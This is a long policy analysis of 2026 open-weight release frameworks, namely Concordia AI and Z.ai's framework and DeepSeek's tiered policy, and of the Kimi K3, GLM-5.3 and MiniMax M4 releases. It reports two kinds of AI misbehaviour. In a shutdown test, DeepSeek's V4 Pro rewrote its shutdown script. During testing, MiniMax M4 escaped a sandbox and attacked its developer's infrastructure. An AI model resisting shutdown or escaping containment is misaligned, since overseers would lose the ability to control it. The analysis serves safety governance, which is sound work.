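In the second kind of analysis, the developer estimates the model's marginal risk by comparing it with existing models and tools. Tse and colleagues use the comparison to decide how much scrutiny a release needs:

| Compared with the best closed models | What the framework recommends |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release |
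| About equal | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests and self-governance |

Using closed models as the baseline is questionable because a criminal cannot use a closed model as freely as a downloaded one. If the best closed model can run a cyberattack but its safeguards usually prevent this, an open model of equal ability could add a lot of danger, but the table would give it only the middle level of scrutiny.

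OpenAI handled the problem more carefully. It compared gpt-oss with other open models. In biology, it also compared it with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to represent the most an attacker might get by bypassing the closed model's refusals. But Zhang points out that marginal risk means little unless evaluators agree on a baseline, which is often difficult.

### When the two analyses disagree

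Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and plans to publish the weights. The developer's testers retrain Heron and find that it can break into a typical hospital's network and lock the patient records without human help. The developer had already classed this ability as past the red line for cyber offence. The testers then retrain two models that other companies published a month earlier and find that both can do the same.

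Under worst-case analysis, the developer should withhold Heron, but marginal-risk analysis suggests that publishing it would change little, since any criminal who wanted such a model could already download one. Withholding Heron would deprive researchers and defenders of a useful tool while making the hospitals hardly any safer.

The framework's wording favours withholding the model. A developer suspends release "whenever" a model crosses a red line, with no exception for abilities that are already available. The comparison with other models determines how closely to examine a release but does not by itself change the model's zone. This is defensible because a third dangerous model may be easier to retrain or more reliable than the first two. The rule also prevents companies from citing their competitors' mistakes to justify a release.

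Suppose the retrained Heron can only help a human attacker work faster, and the developer puts it in the yellow zone. The two other models offer the same help. One developer might keep Heron on its servers for a year because the worst case is serious, while another might publish it after two weeks because the added risk is small. The framework supports both decisions. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and expect them to reach different conclusions about the same model.

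Even in the first case, a determined developer could argue that Heron may no longer exceed the threshold. Thresholds depend partly on societal resilience, so the developer could claim that hospitals have already strengthened their defences in response to the two earlier models and that society can now absorb more risk. Nobody outside the company could refute this argument, because the framework does not specify how to measure resilience.

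### Small risks that add up

Another weakness of marginal-risk analysis is that small increases in risk can add up over repeated releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a hacking test than the best one already available, and every developer considers that increase negligible. After ten releases, the best public model scores 30 points higher.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the scientific evidence, warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up in this way. OpenAI gave the same warning about its own method and advised developers to consider a model's total risk as well as its added risk.

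Tse and colleagues accept the point and ask developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed the appropriate threshold. They do not say how often to do this or which way the threshold should move. One developer might lower it because the total danger has grown, while another might raise it because the same abilities are now common. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a certain date, would at least show the total increase. The red lines provide some protection because they do not rise with each release, but only if developers can tell when a model has reached one.

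### Thresholds without numbers

The framework gives no score, probability or amount of damage at which a model counts as yellow or red. Tse and colleagues prefer a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions to a separate test for each. A good argument for this is that models soon master any particular test, and a developer that knows the threshold can train its model to stay just below it. The right limit also depends on defences that change over time.

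But a developer under pressure to publish can adjust a holistic judgment to suit the result it wants. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends a stricter standard, in which developers state the greatest risk they will accept as a probability and severity of harm, and connect it to indicators they can measure. The framework did not have to choose these numbers for the whole industry. It could have asked each developer to choose them before training and publish them, so that outsiders could notice if a developer changed its limit shortly before a release.

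### Loss of control

The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human instructions and people cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this risk greater than offering the same model as a hosted service would. They promise to add loss of control if such evidence appears.

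Yet the red-zone rule refers to all the red lines in Framework 2.0, and a footnote lists loss of control among them. A developer must therefore suspend the release of a model that crosses the loss-of-control line, although the open-weight framework does not call for any check for this risk. A developer that also applies Framework 2.0 will test for loss of control, but perhaps only in the original model. The worst-case tests in the companion concentrate on what malicious users could do.

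Some evidence already suggested otherwise, including V4 Pro's behaviour in shutdown tests without guardrails and Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding on bad training data and dishonesty. Both results give a developer reason to repeat its loss-of-control tests on retrained copies, though neither shows that a published model would escape human control.

### A developer as co-author

Z.ai helped write rules for a kind of release that its own business depends on. It also supplied the framework's example of good practice, GLM-5.3, and the evidence cited for it is the company's own announcement. In August 2026, shortly before Z.ai released the weights, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the company considered the model a rival to frontier Western systems in cybersecurity.

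Anthropic judged the release very differently. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes an October report in which Anthropic called the model a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. The framework does not mention the dispute, and readers cannot tell from it which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in or what tests of retrained versions had found.

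A developer's participation also has advantages. Z.ai knows which measures a company can carry out, and competitors may take a text more seriously when one of their own has helped write it. Publishing a red-zone model would also be awkward for Z.ai after endorsing a rule against doing so. However, the framework makes recommendations to developers in general and contains no promise by Z.ai to apply them to its next model. It therefore does not replace the policy with company-specific thresholds that Z.ai had promised in Seoul.

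### The four questions

1. **Is publishing the weights a separate decision?** Yes. A developer should also repeat the relevant tests whenever the release mode changes, so it cannot rely on the results that cleared a hosted service.

2. **Is there a stated level of risk or capability?** There are stated red and yellow lines, which open-weight models reach at a lower capability than hosted ones. The developer decides how much lower.

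3. **Must a developer delay or withhold the weights?** In the red zone, yes, for as long as the model stays there. In the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict or stage access, but it can publish the weights in the end without meeting any stated condition.

4. **Who decides, and does anyone outside learn of it?** The developer decides. Tse and colleagues recommend full access for auditors before release and detailed documentation with the weights, but they do not give auditors a veto. A developer need not announce which zone it chose, and if it withholds a model, the public may never hear of the decision.

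## DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote their framework for developers in general, and it is not binding. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for its own models. Under them, if a model matches the best closed models in a dangerous field, DeepSeek may publish its weights only after documenting that the remaining risk is safely below a red line.

DeepSeek posted the rules on its website's Transparency Center in a 12-page document, the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) repeats a description of the document as China's first risk policy for frontier models tailored to open-weight distribution. The November framework came earlier, so the description can be true only if it refers to policies that companies write for themselves.

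The document may have been online only briefly. The news site Guancha (观察者网), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), reported that it disappeared from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, but gave no reason. Guancha described the contents from copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek may have taken the document down only to correct it. Removing the summary does not cancel the internal policy behind it, but does make it easier for the company to depart from that policy.

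### What prompted it

DeepSeek explains the policy in general terms. In the opening passage, which National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reproduced in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), it cites rapid gains in AI capability and growing research suggesting that frontier models may be able to cause "systemic" consequences, but no particular model or incident.

Several events that autumn could have influenced the company:

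- On 18 November, OpenAI described its safety controls and disclosed that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards.
- On 25 November, Concordia AI published the assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned.
- On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limits on the speed at which AI helps to build its successors. Anthropic had also postponed a training run from November to January.
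- Alibaba and Tencent announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make publishing the weights safer.

The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026) also connects the policy's timing with warnings from American companies about encryption. None of this establishes what caused the policy. The assessment is the most closely connected, since DeepSeek paid for it, but the assessment and the policy were published only eight days apart. DeepSeek had probably been working on the policy for longer than that, and may have ordered the assessment as part of the same effort.

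DeepSeek also wanted to reassure developers that it would continue to publish weights. Zhao (赵, 2026) writes in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the company's stated aim is to manage the risks of open weights while preserving their value, without treating openness itself as a risk. The new policy specifies some of the "appropriate safety measures" for open source that DeepSeek promised when it endorsed the AIIA's commitments in 2024.

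### Separate approvals for the service and the weights

DeepSeek distributes models through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. Most of the weights are under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute a model with very few conditions. The policy requires a separate approval for each channel, so approval to launch a hosted service does not cover releasing the weights.

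Before either kind of release, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to explain the difference between the first two questions. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is only able to deceive people from one that is also inclined to do so.

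The answer to the third question can differ by channel. For a hosted service, evaluators can take into account filters that block dangerous requests. For open weights, they turn off these service-level safeguards and test the model again.

In Concordia AI's shutdown test, for example, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script more than three times as often without guardrails as with them. A team could reasonably use the result with guardrails when approving the hosted service, but it should use the result without them when approving release of the weights.

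A test without guardrails is still easier to pass than the worst-case analysis that Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend, because the model keeps its refusal training. Press accounts of the policy describe no test in which DeepSeek retrains the model as an attacker would.

### Four risk areas and three tiers

The policy covers risks from powerful abilities that people can use for both good and harm. DeepSeek groups them into four areas:

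- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** it could make it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it could use persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people, or a few people who make very important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** people could no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model. Warning signs include copying itself, improving itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.

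In each area, DeepSeek compares a candidate with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models that companies offer through APIs, and this comparison determines the tier.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
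| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line, and approval by the ethics committee |

Accounts differ on whether testing without guardrails is also compulsory at L1. Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists it among the conditions for L2. But Zhao, Guancha and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that DeepSeek applies it to every model whose weights it plans to publish. The accounts are consistent if DeepSeek tests all these models and the L2 rule explicitly makes completing the test a condition of approval.

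At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after publication. It says it filters its training data and trains models to behave safely, but the available descriptions do not show that the filtering removes specific dangerous knowledge, which is the more durable kind of protection. DeepSeek also lists licence and acceptable-use terms covering the harms in the policy. The standard MIT licence has no such restrictions, so DeepSeek would need to add separate terms or choose a different licence, and would still be relying on attackers to obey the terms.

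L2 requires DeepSeek only to consider a staged release. The ethics committee could discuss one, reject it and approve immediate publication of the weights.

DeepSeek also has a general rule that it will not go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), lists the alternatives as pausing the release, using a different version of the model, or removing the dangerous ability. This rule could also block the release of an L1 model, but evaluators would have to find the risk through the standard assessment, without a red-line analysis.

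### How one L3 rating governs the release

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Lantern and wants to publish the weights in March. The scores below are invented, and a real assessment would use many tests in each area.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Lantern | Lantern's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 64 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 58 | 75 | 51 | L1 |
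| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 78 | 73 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 40 | L1 |

Lantern's average score is 61.5, compared with about 73 for the closed model. An overall ranking would put Lantern in L2, but DeepSeek rates each area separately, and Lantern's weak knowledge of biology does not reduce the risk that its hacking skills pose to companies.

The two L1 ratings require only the standard assessment. For manipulation, DeepSeek has to complete the L2 steps, including a red-line analysis. It could finish all of this successfully and still be unable to publish the weights, because a single set contains all of Lantern's abilities and the L3 rating for cyberattacks applies to all of them.

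The evaluators now turn off the service filters and test what Lantern can do in an attack. They find that it easily breaks into poorly maintained networks but repeatedly fails against well-defended ones, even with good tools and extra attempts. If the red line concerns independent attacks on well-defended networks, the evaluators may be able to document a safety margin. The committee could then approve publication.

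If Lantern instead succeeds in one attack out of five, the evaluators cannot credibly claim a margin, and DeepSeek has to withhold the weights. The company could still approve the hosted service if filters, usage limits and account checks reduced the risk enough.

DeepSeek might then try to remove some of Lantern's hacking ability. Suppose its score falls to 71, which puts it in L2. If a user could bring the score back to 82 with a few days of retraining, attackers would not be limited to the L2 version. DeepSeek would have to try restoring the ability in its own tests before relying on the new score.

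### What happens when a competitor publishes first

Suppose DeepSeek withholds Lantern in March. In June, another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 84 for cyberattacks and beats Lantern in the other three areas as well. The leading closed models have also improved. Lantern is unchanged, but it now ranks below the strongest open-weight model in every area, and all four of its ratings fall to L1.

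DeepSeek's committee would presumably remember what it learned in March, and the general rule against unacceptable risk would still allow it to withhold the weights. A new DeepSeek model with the same abilities is more of a concern, because evaluators who first rated it in June would place it directly in L1 and might never run the red-line analysis that stopped Lantern.

A competitor's decision can therefore raise the level at which DeepSeek may publish under its standard procedure, even if the competitor has no safety policy or its model is past a red line. Any other developer that adopted DeepSeek's tiers would get the same freedom.

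The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. When companies improve their closed models, a DeepSeek model of fixed ability can drop from L3 to L2, where the accounts mention no requirement for a documented margin. If open-weight models overtake closed ones in some area, a model can meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. For example, a model scoring 83 would be below an open-weight model at 84 and above a closed one at 82. DeepSeek should use the stricter tier in such a case, but the published descriptions leave this unresolved.

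#### The defence from marginal risk

DeepSeek can defend its tiers on grounds of marginal risk. After June, a criminal who wants help with hacking can download the competitor's model, so withholding Lantern would mainly deprive defenders of a tool.

Relative tiers are also easier to apply, because evaluators can usually tell which of two models does better on a test more reliably than they can estimate how much harm either would cause. The comparison remains useful when researchers replace tests that have become too easy, whereas a fixed score on an old test may soon mean little.

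The system could work well if every developer followed it. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs a red-line analysis, so if developers drew the red lines consistently and respected them, open-weight models could become only as capable as the lines allow. L1 models would not raise that limit, because each would be weaker than a published model that had already passed the analysis.

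DeepSeek has little reason to assume this, because most open-weight models did poorly in the review by Paskov and colleagues. The strongest downloadable model in a given area could easily come from a developer that never checked it for the danger in question. DeepSeek would then be using that developer's omission to justify checking its own model less thoroughly.

The defence also fails if the weaker model is more useful to attackers in practice. If the competitor's model needs a room full of expensive processors and Lantern runs on one good desktop computer, publishing Lantern would give the ability to many people who could not run the stronger model. The same problem arises if Lantern is easier to retrain. It might start two points behind the competitor's model and finish six points ahead after an attacker has retrained both.

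The harm from a second release also depends on its timing. If a dangerous model has been public for only a few days, hosting companies may still be able to limit its spread, and a second model of similar ability would make their work much harder. Defenders might also need several months to repair the flaws that the first model can exploit, so a second release could do more harm in June than in December.

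Finally, the tiers do little about small risks that add up over many releases. DeepSeek sensibly requires its evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, but the cumulative figure does not change the model's tier. For an L1 model, it would matter only if the evaluators found the total serious enough to invoke the general rule.

DeepSeek could keep the benefits of comparison and close the largest gap by allowing L1 treatment only when the stronger open-weight model has passed a credible red-line analysis. If nobody had examined that model, DeepSeek would examine its own model.

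Under the present rule, DeepSeek would probably have rated V4 Pro L1 throughout, because its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could then have published the weights without asking the committee. The shutdown result might have worried evaluators during the standard assessment, but it would not have raised the tier, because the tiers compare only what models can do, not how readily they do it.

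### Red lines from Framework 2.0

For its red-line analysis, DeepSeek uses five kinds of red line from Framework 2.0 across its own four risk areas. The number of categories probably differs because Framework 2.0 treats biological and chemical risks separately. Evaluators also follow that framework's E-T-C analysis.

Unlike the tiers, the red lines are fixed. A competitor can change Lantern's tier by publishing a stronger model, but a model attacking a hospital on its own would be no more acceptable. Because DeepSeek borrowed the lines, outsiders can also check its decisions against a public text, and the company will find it harder to draft convenient limits for its next model.

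But Framework 2.0 was a weak source for this purpose, because it has no separate thresholds for open weights. The press accounts do not mention the lower threshold that Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend for open-weight models. DeepSeek could lower the threshold through its analysis of the deployment environment, but its evaluators would have to decide by how much.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. For each identified harm, the evaluators record its severity and likelihood, the uncertainty in their estimate and the sources of that uncertainty, and the marginal and cumulative contributions. This record is more useful than a bare conclusion that the model is safe, because a later reviewer can see which assumption was wrong.

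The policy still does not settle how large the safety margin has to be. One evaluator might accept a model that fails at nine out of ten attempted attacks, and another might require a hundred failures in a row. A defensible margin would at least exceed the likely error in the tests and the improvement attackers could get by retraining the model and giving it better tools. Cheng considers measuring this margin one of the policy's main unsolved problems.

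Concordia AI helped write the red lines, and DeepSeek has paid it to assess a model. The assessment was quite critical, so there is no sign that the fee softened the findings. But if DeepSeek used Concordia AI for future L3 models, it would be relying on one outside group both to define the danger and to look for it.

### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has set up an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee to supervise the policy, review major changes and receive reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish the weights of any L2 or L3 model. The committee's members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

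This mix gives the committee the knowledge it needs, since engineers can explain what a model does and lawyers can point out obligations that engineers might miss. But several members may also work for teams that benefit from a quick release. The published descriptions do not specify how the committee votes or whether its safety members can block a decision. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but nothing suggests they would have a vote.

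DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester into changing a result. The separation gives less protection once the result reaches the committee, where management and product staff help decide what it means.

The rating also determines whether the committee must approve a release. Models rated L1 don't need approval, so a mistaken comparison could keep the committee from considering a release at all. It would be safer if the committee reviewed the rating itself in close cases, in addition to reviewing models rated L2 or above.

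### What DeepSeek will disclose

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card (a document describing the model) with each general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report when appropriate. According to Cheng, these will cover the model's design, training data, distribution channels, licence and known limitations. They will also include a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of internal and external test results, the main conclusions and the reasons for the release.

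This is a substantial improvement on the AIIA's commitments, which ask for a general description of a model and its risks. If DeepSeek publishes a card that omits the statement, outsiders will notice. They can also compare DeepSeek's reasons from one model to the next.

Outsiders will find it harder to check an L3 decision. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin internally, but ChinaTechNews reports that it does not commit to publishing the full analysis. A reader of the card might learn that the company found a sufficient margin without learning what the model did in the decisive tests. Cheng's list of items also omits the model's tier in each area.

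Decisions to withhold weights will be even less visible. If DeepSeek offers a model only through its API, the card should show that the weights can't be downloaded, but DeepSeek need not disclose whether the model failed a red-line analysis or the company preferred to sell access. If DeepSeek offers neither API access nor weights, it may not publish a card.

After publishing weights, DeepSeek will follow press coverage and research about the model and accept reports of problems through its contact channels. The company can use this information to improve its next model or warn the organisations that host the current one.

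### The four questions

1. **Is publishing the weights a separate decision?** Yes. DeepSeek assesses and approves the hosted service and the weights separately, and tests the weights without service-level safeguards.

2. **Is there a stated level of risk or capability?** There are two kinds. The tiers depend on what other developers' models can do, so their boundaries move. The red lines are more stable but have no numerical limits, and DeepSeek carries out a full red-line analysis only for models in L2 and L3.

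3. **Must the developer delay or withhold the weights?** Yes, at L3, unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient safety margin. At L2, it must withhold them until it has completed the required steps and the committee has approved. At L1, only the standard assessment or the general rule on unacceptable risk can prevent publication.

4. **Who decides, and does anyone outside learn of it?** DeepSeek decides, through its ethics committee for L2 and L3 models. The public should receive a summary of the tests and the reasons for each release, but has no right to see the full margin analysis or to learn why DeepSeek withheld a model.

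## Three release decisions of 2026: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M4

Three leading Chinese developers handled model releases differently in 2026. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, about ten days after launching the model as a hosted service. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. On 3 December, the day DeepSeek posted its release policy, MiniMax launched a new flagship model, M4, and kept some of the model's hacking ability out of the public version. Accounts of the three releases do not mention any framework or capability threshold that decided them.

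### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Moonshot also put up a Hugging Face page with a countdown to 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) promised open weights on that date and an email to anyone who signed up. A public countdown makes it hard for a developer to change its plan in response to a late test result.

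K3's weights appeared on time or slightly early. Roo (2026) dates them to 26 July and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, to 27 July, a difference that time zones may explain. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at each step. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the files at 1.56 terabytes. Few people could run a model that large at home, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the necessary hardware.

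Sources disagree about K3's licence. Lv calls it a modified MIT licence, the kind Moonshot had used for Kimi K2. Under K2's terms, as Willison quotes them, a company had to display the name "Kimi K2" if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than 20 million dollars a month. Roo writes that K3 came with a new licence containing a specific commercial threshold, and that much of the coverage got this wrong. Roo's account is more credible because it addresses the error directly. In either case, the reported condition concerns large businesses and would not apply to a hacker using K3 privately.

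The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested K3 in July. They used the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn flaws in real, well-protected software into working attacks. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can make the target run any program. K3 did not achieve this on any task, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

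This result measures K3's ability to attack and reveals little about its safeguards. The article says that the closed models ran without safeguards but not whether K3 did. If K3 tried every task and failed, the result supports Moonshot's decision to publish. The result is less reassuring if K3 sometimes refused, because a user with the weights can remove the refusals. The article dates the test only to July, so the institutes may have finished before or after the weights came out, and there is no sign that Moonshot waited for them.

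Moonshot did not break a promise, because it had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA's. It therefore had no written duty even to define a level of risk. The government test suggests that its decision may have been reasonable, but a less favorable result would not have obliged it to stop the release.

Moonshot has since "reportedly" disclosed new limits to curb misuse of its models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Ma does not specify whether the limits concern hacking, or whether they apply to the hosted service, future weights or both.

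### GLM-5.3: the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the announcement's title as "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and greatly extended the later training.

The word "emergent" is only partly accurate. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's ability to exploit those flaws "developed faster than we expected". A developer that had forecast this ability before training, as the Shanghai framework recommends, would have had more time to decide how to release the model.

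Z.ai planned to release the model in stages. According to the plan quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), selected security partners would test the model first in controlled settings, wider access and the API would follow, and Z.ai would publish the complete weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

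Reports disagree about who could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access, but Interconnects found the model already available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding plan, which started at 18 dollars a month. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* probably resolves the conflict, reporting that Z.ai had reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners and had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. Ordinary subscribers would therefore have had the model from the first day, but with safeguards and without those features.

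In a Reuters report quoted by eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The two weeks ended on 28 August, and Z.ai then published the full weights. It had not announced a licence for GLM-5.3 at launch, whereas GLM-5.2 was under the MIT licence.

Z.ai treated the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash differently. In August it confirmed that Flash was Ox Alpha, an anonymous model hosted on OpenRouter and other platforms, where users had been trying it. Z.ai published the 320-billion-parameter model's weights with the announcement, under the MIT licence, apparently while the larger model's weights were still on hold. It announced no period of safety testing between naming the model and publishing it.

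A smaller model may well be worse at hacking, which would justify the difference. But it is also cheaper to run and easier to retrain, so a low score before retraining would not be enough. Z.ai could have shown that the distinction was sound by publishing both models' cyber scores before and after retraining.

### How dangerous GLM-5.3 looked

The model card gives results on three hacking tests. In CyberGym, a model looks for known vulnerabilities in source code and proves it has found them by triggering an error. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether the model can then use a vulnerability to build an attack.

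| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percentage of 1,507 tasks | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours / six hours | 105 / 130 | 29 / 39 | 36 / 70 | 216 / 293 |
| ExploitBench, average score over 41 tasks | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest CyberGym score of the eight models on the card, but the lead was small. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 13 August, one day before Z.ai's announcement, scored 83.3. Attackers who wanted a downloadable model for finding known flaws therefore gained little from GLM-5.3.

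The more serious change was in exploitation. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks within two hours as its predecessor did, and its ExploitBench score was about 70 per cent higher than K3's. It still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks in six hours, compared with 15 per cent for GLM-5.3.

The time limits may make the gap between GLM-5.3 and K3 look larger than it is in practice. Z.ai adjusted the limits for each model's typical output speed, and it treated GLM-5.3 as almost three times as fast as K3. When the limit rose from two hours to six, K3's total nearly doubled, while GLM-5.3's rose by about a quarter. An attacker running K3 on private hardware could let it work for days.

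*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the government test of K3 as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. The test is reassuring about K3, but it cannot show whether alarm is excessive for a model that scores much higher on the same benchmark. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view on 17 August, when he linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, so Brockman also had a commercial interest in the argument.

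Z.ai also presented the model as a tool for defence. On launch day, it opened a public ledger of security flaws that its models had found. eWeek counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. According to baeke.info (2026), Chinese security teams worked with Z.ai and experts reviewed the findings. Axios reported that over 1,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity, but baeke.info described 1,097 as medium to high.

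### What the delay achieved

The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model and let the company watch early use. Z.ai used an automated classifier to detect harmful requests and also checked the model's written reasoning. Interconnects concluded that such safety work "barely matters" once true open weights are on the way. That is too dismissive of the testing, which could have revealed a reason not to publish, but it is right about the monitoring. Both safeguards run on Z.ai's servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

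A delay can also help defenders by giving them time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs to help with this. But baeke.info reported that Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws in its ledger and was keeping the details of the rest private, which is usually done to give maintainers time to prepare repairs. If most of those flaws were still open two weeks later, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could look for them independently. Z.ai could have tied the release to progress on the repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the critical flaws. Instead, it settled on two weeks without knowing how long the repairs would take.

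Z.ai said it would publish the weights once the evaluations were "complete", but it did not say that the model had to pass them. It named no score, type of attack or partner's opinion that would have led it to withhold the weights.

Suppose a partner had retrained GLM-5.3 during the two weeks and raised its six-hour ExploitGym total from 130 tasks to 290, about the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. One manager at Z.ai might have found this unacceptable, while another might have pointed out that closed models could already do as much. The company's public statements contained no rule for settling the disagreement. Z.ai had promised thresholds in Seoul in 2024 but never published them, and the open-weight framework it wrote with Concordia AI did not appear until November.

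The benchmark scores Z.ai disclosed at launch are more informative than many developers' documentation. However, the model card includes no results from the two-week evaluation. It does not name the partners, describe what they tried or report whether they retrained the model, and it cites no framework or threshold. Outsiders can therefore see how well GLM-5.3 attacked software in Z.ai's own tests, but not why Z.ai judged the weights safe to publish. By October, Anthropic was calling the model a major cyberattack risk, and Z.ai had published no evaluation that would let readers judge which company was right.

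The model spread widely, and its Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in one month. Many of those downloads may be automated or repeated, so the figure is not a count of people. The page also lists 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and three versions that other users had trained further.

### MiniMax M4

In its announcement, MiniMax describes M4 as a model with 2.74 trillion parameters that uses 66 billion at any one step. The company places it at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models". Ma reports that MiniMax also said the public version lacks some of M4's abilities, which only a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions" would receive.

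The abilities that MiniMax reported help to explain the restriction. During testing and training, according to Ma's account of the company's statement, M4 did the following:

- It broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks.
- It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code.
- It combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program.
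- It gained higher privileges on an outside computer and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its internal security.

Linking several flaws into one attack goes beyond helping a human attacker and is close to what Shanghai AI Laboratory calls autonomy. An escape from a test environment also raises the question of control. A developer following the laboratory's framework would have to decide whether M4 had reached a red line for either danger. The available accounts of MiniMax's statement mention no such assessment, framework or threshold. MiniMax had also not published the thresholds it promised when it joined the Seoul commitments.

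CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) calls the unrestricted model a "cyber edition" and says vetted research institutions will get it. It is unclear who does the vetting and whether the institutions will receive the weights or only hosted access. If MiniMax hands over the weights, a single theft or leak could make the unrestricted model permanently public.

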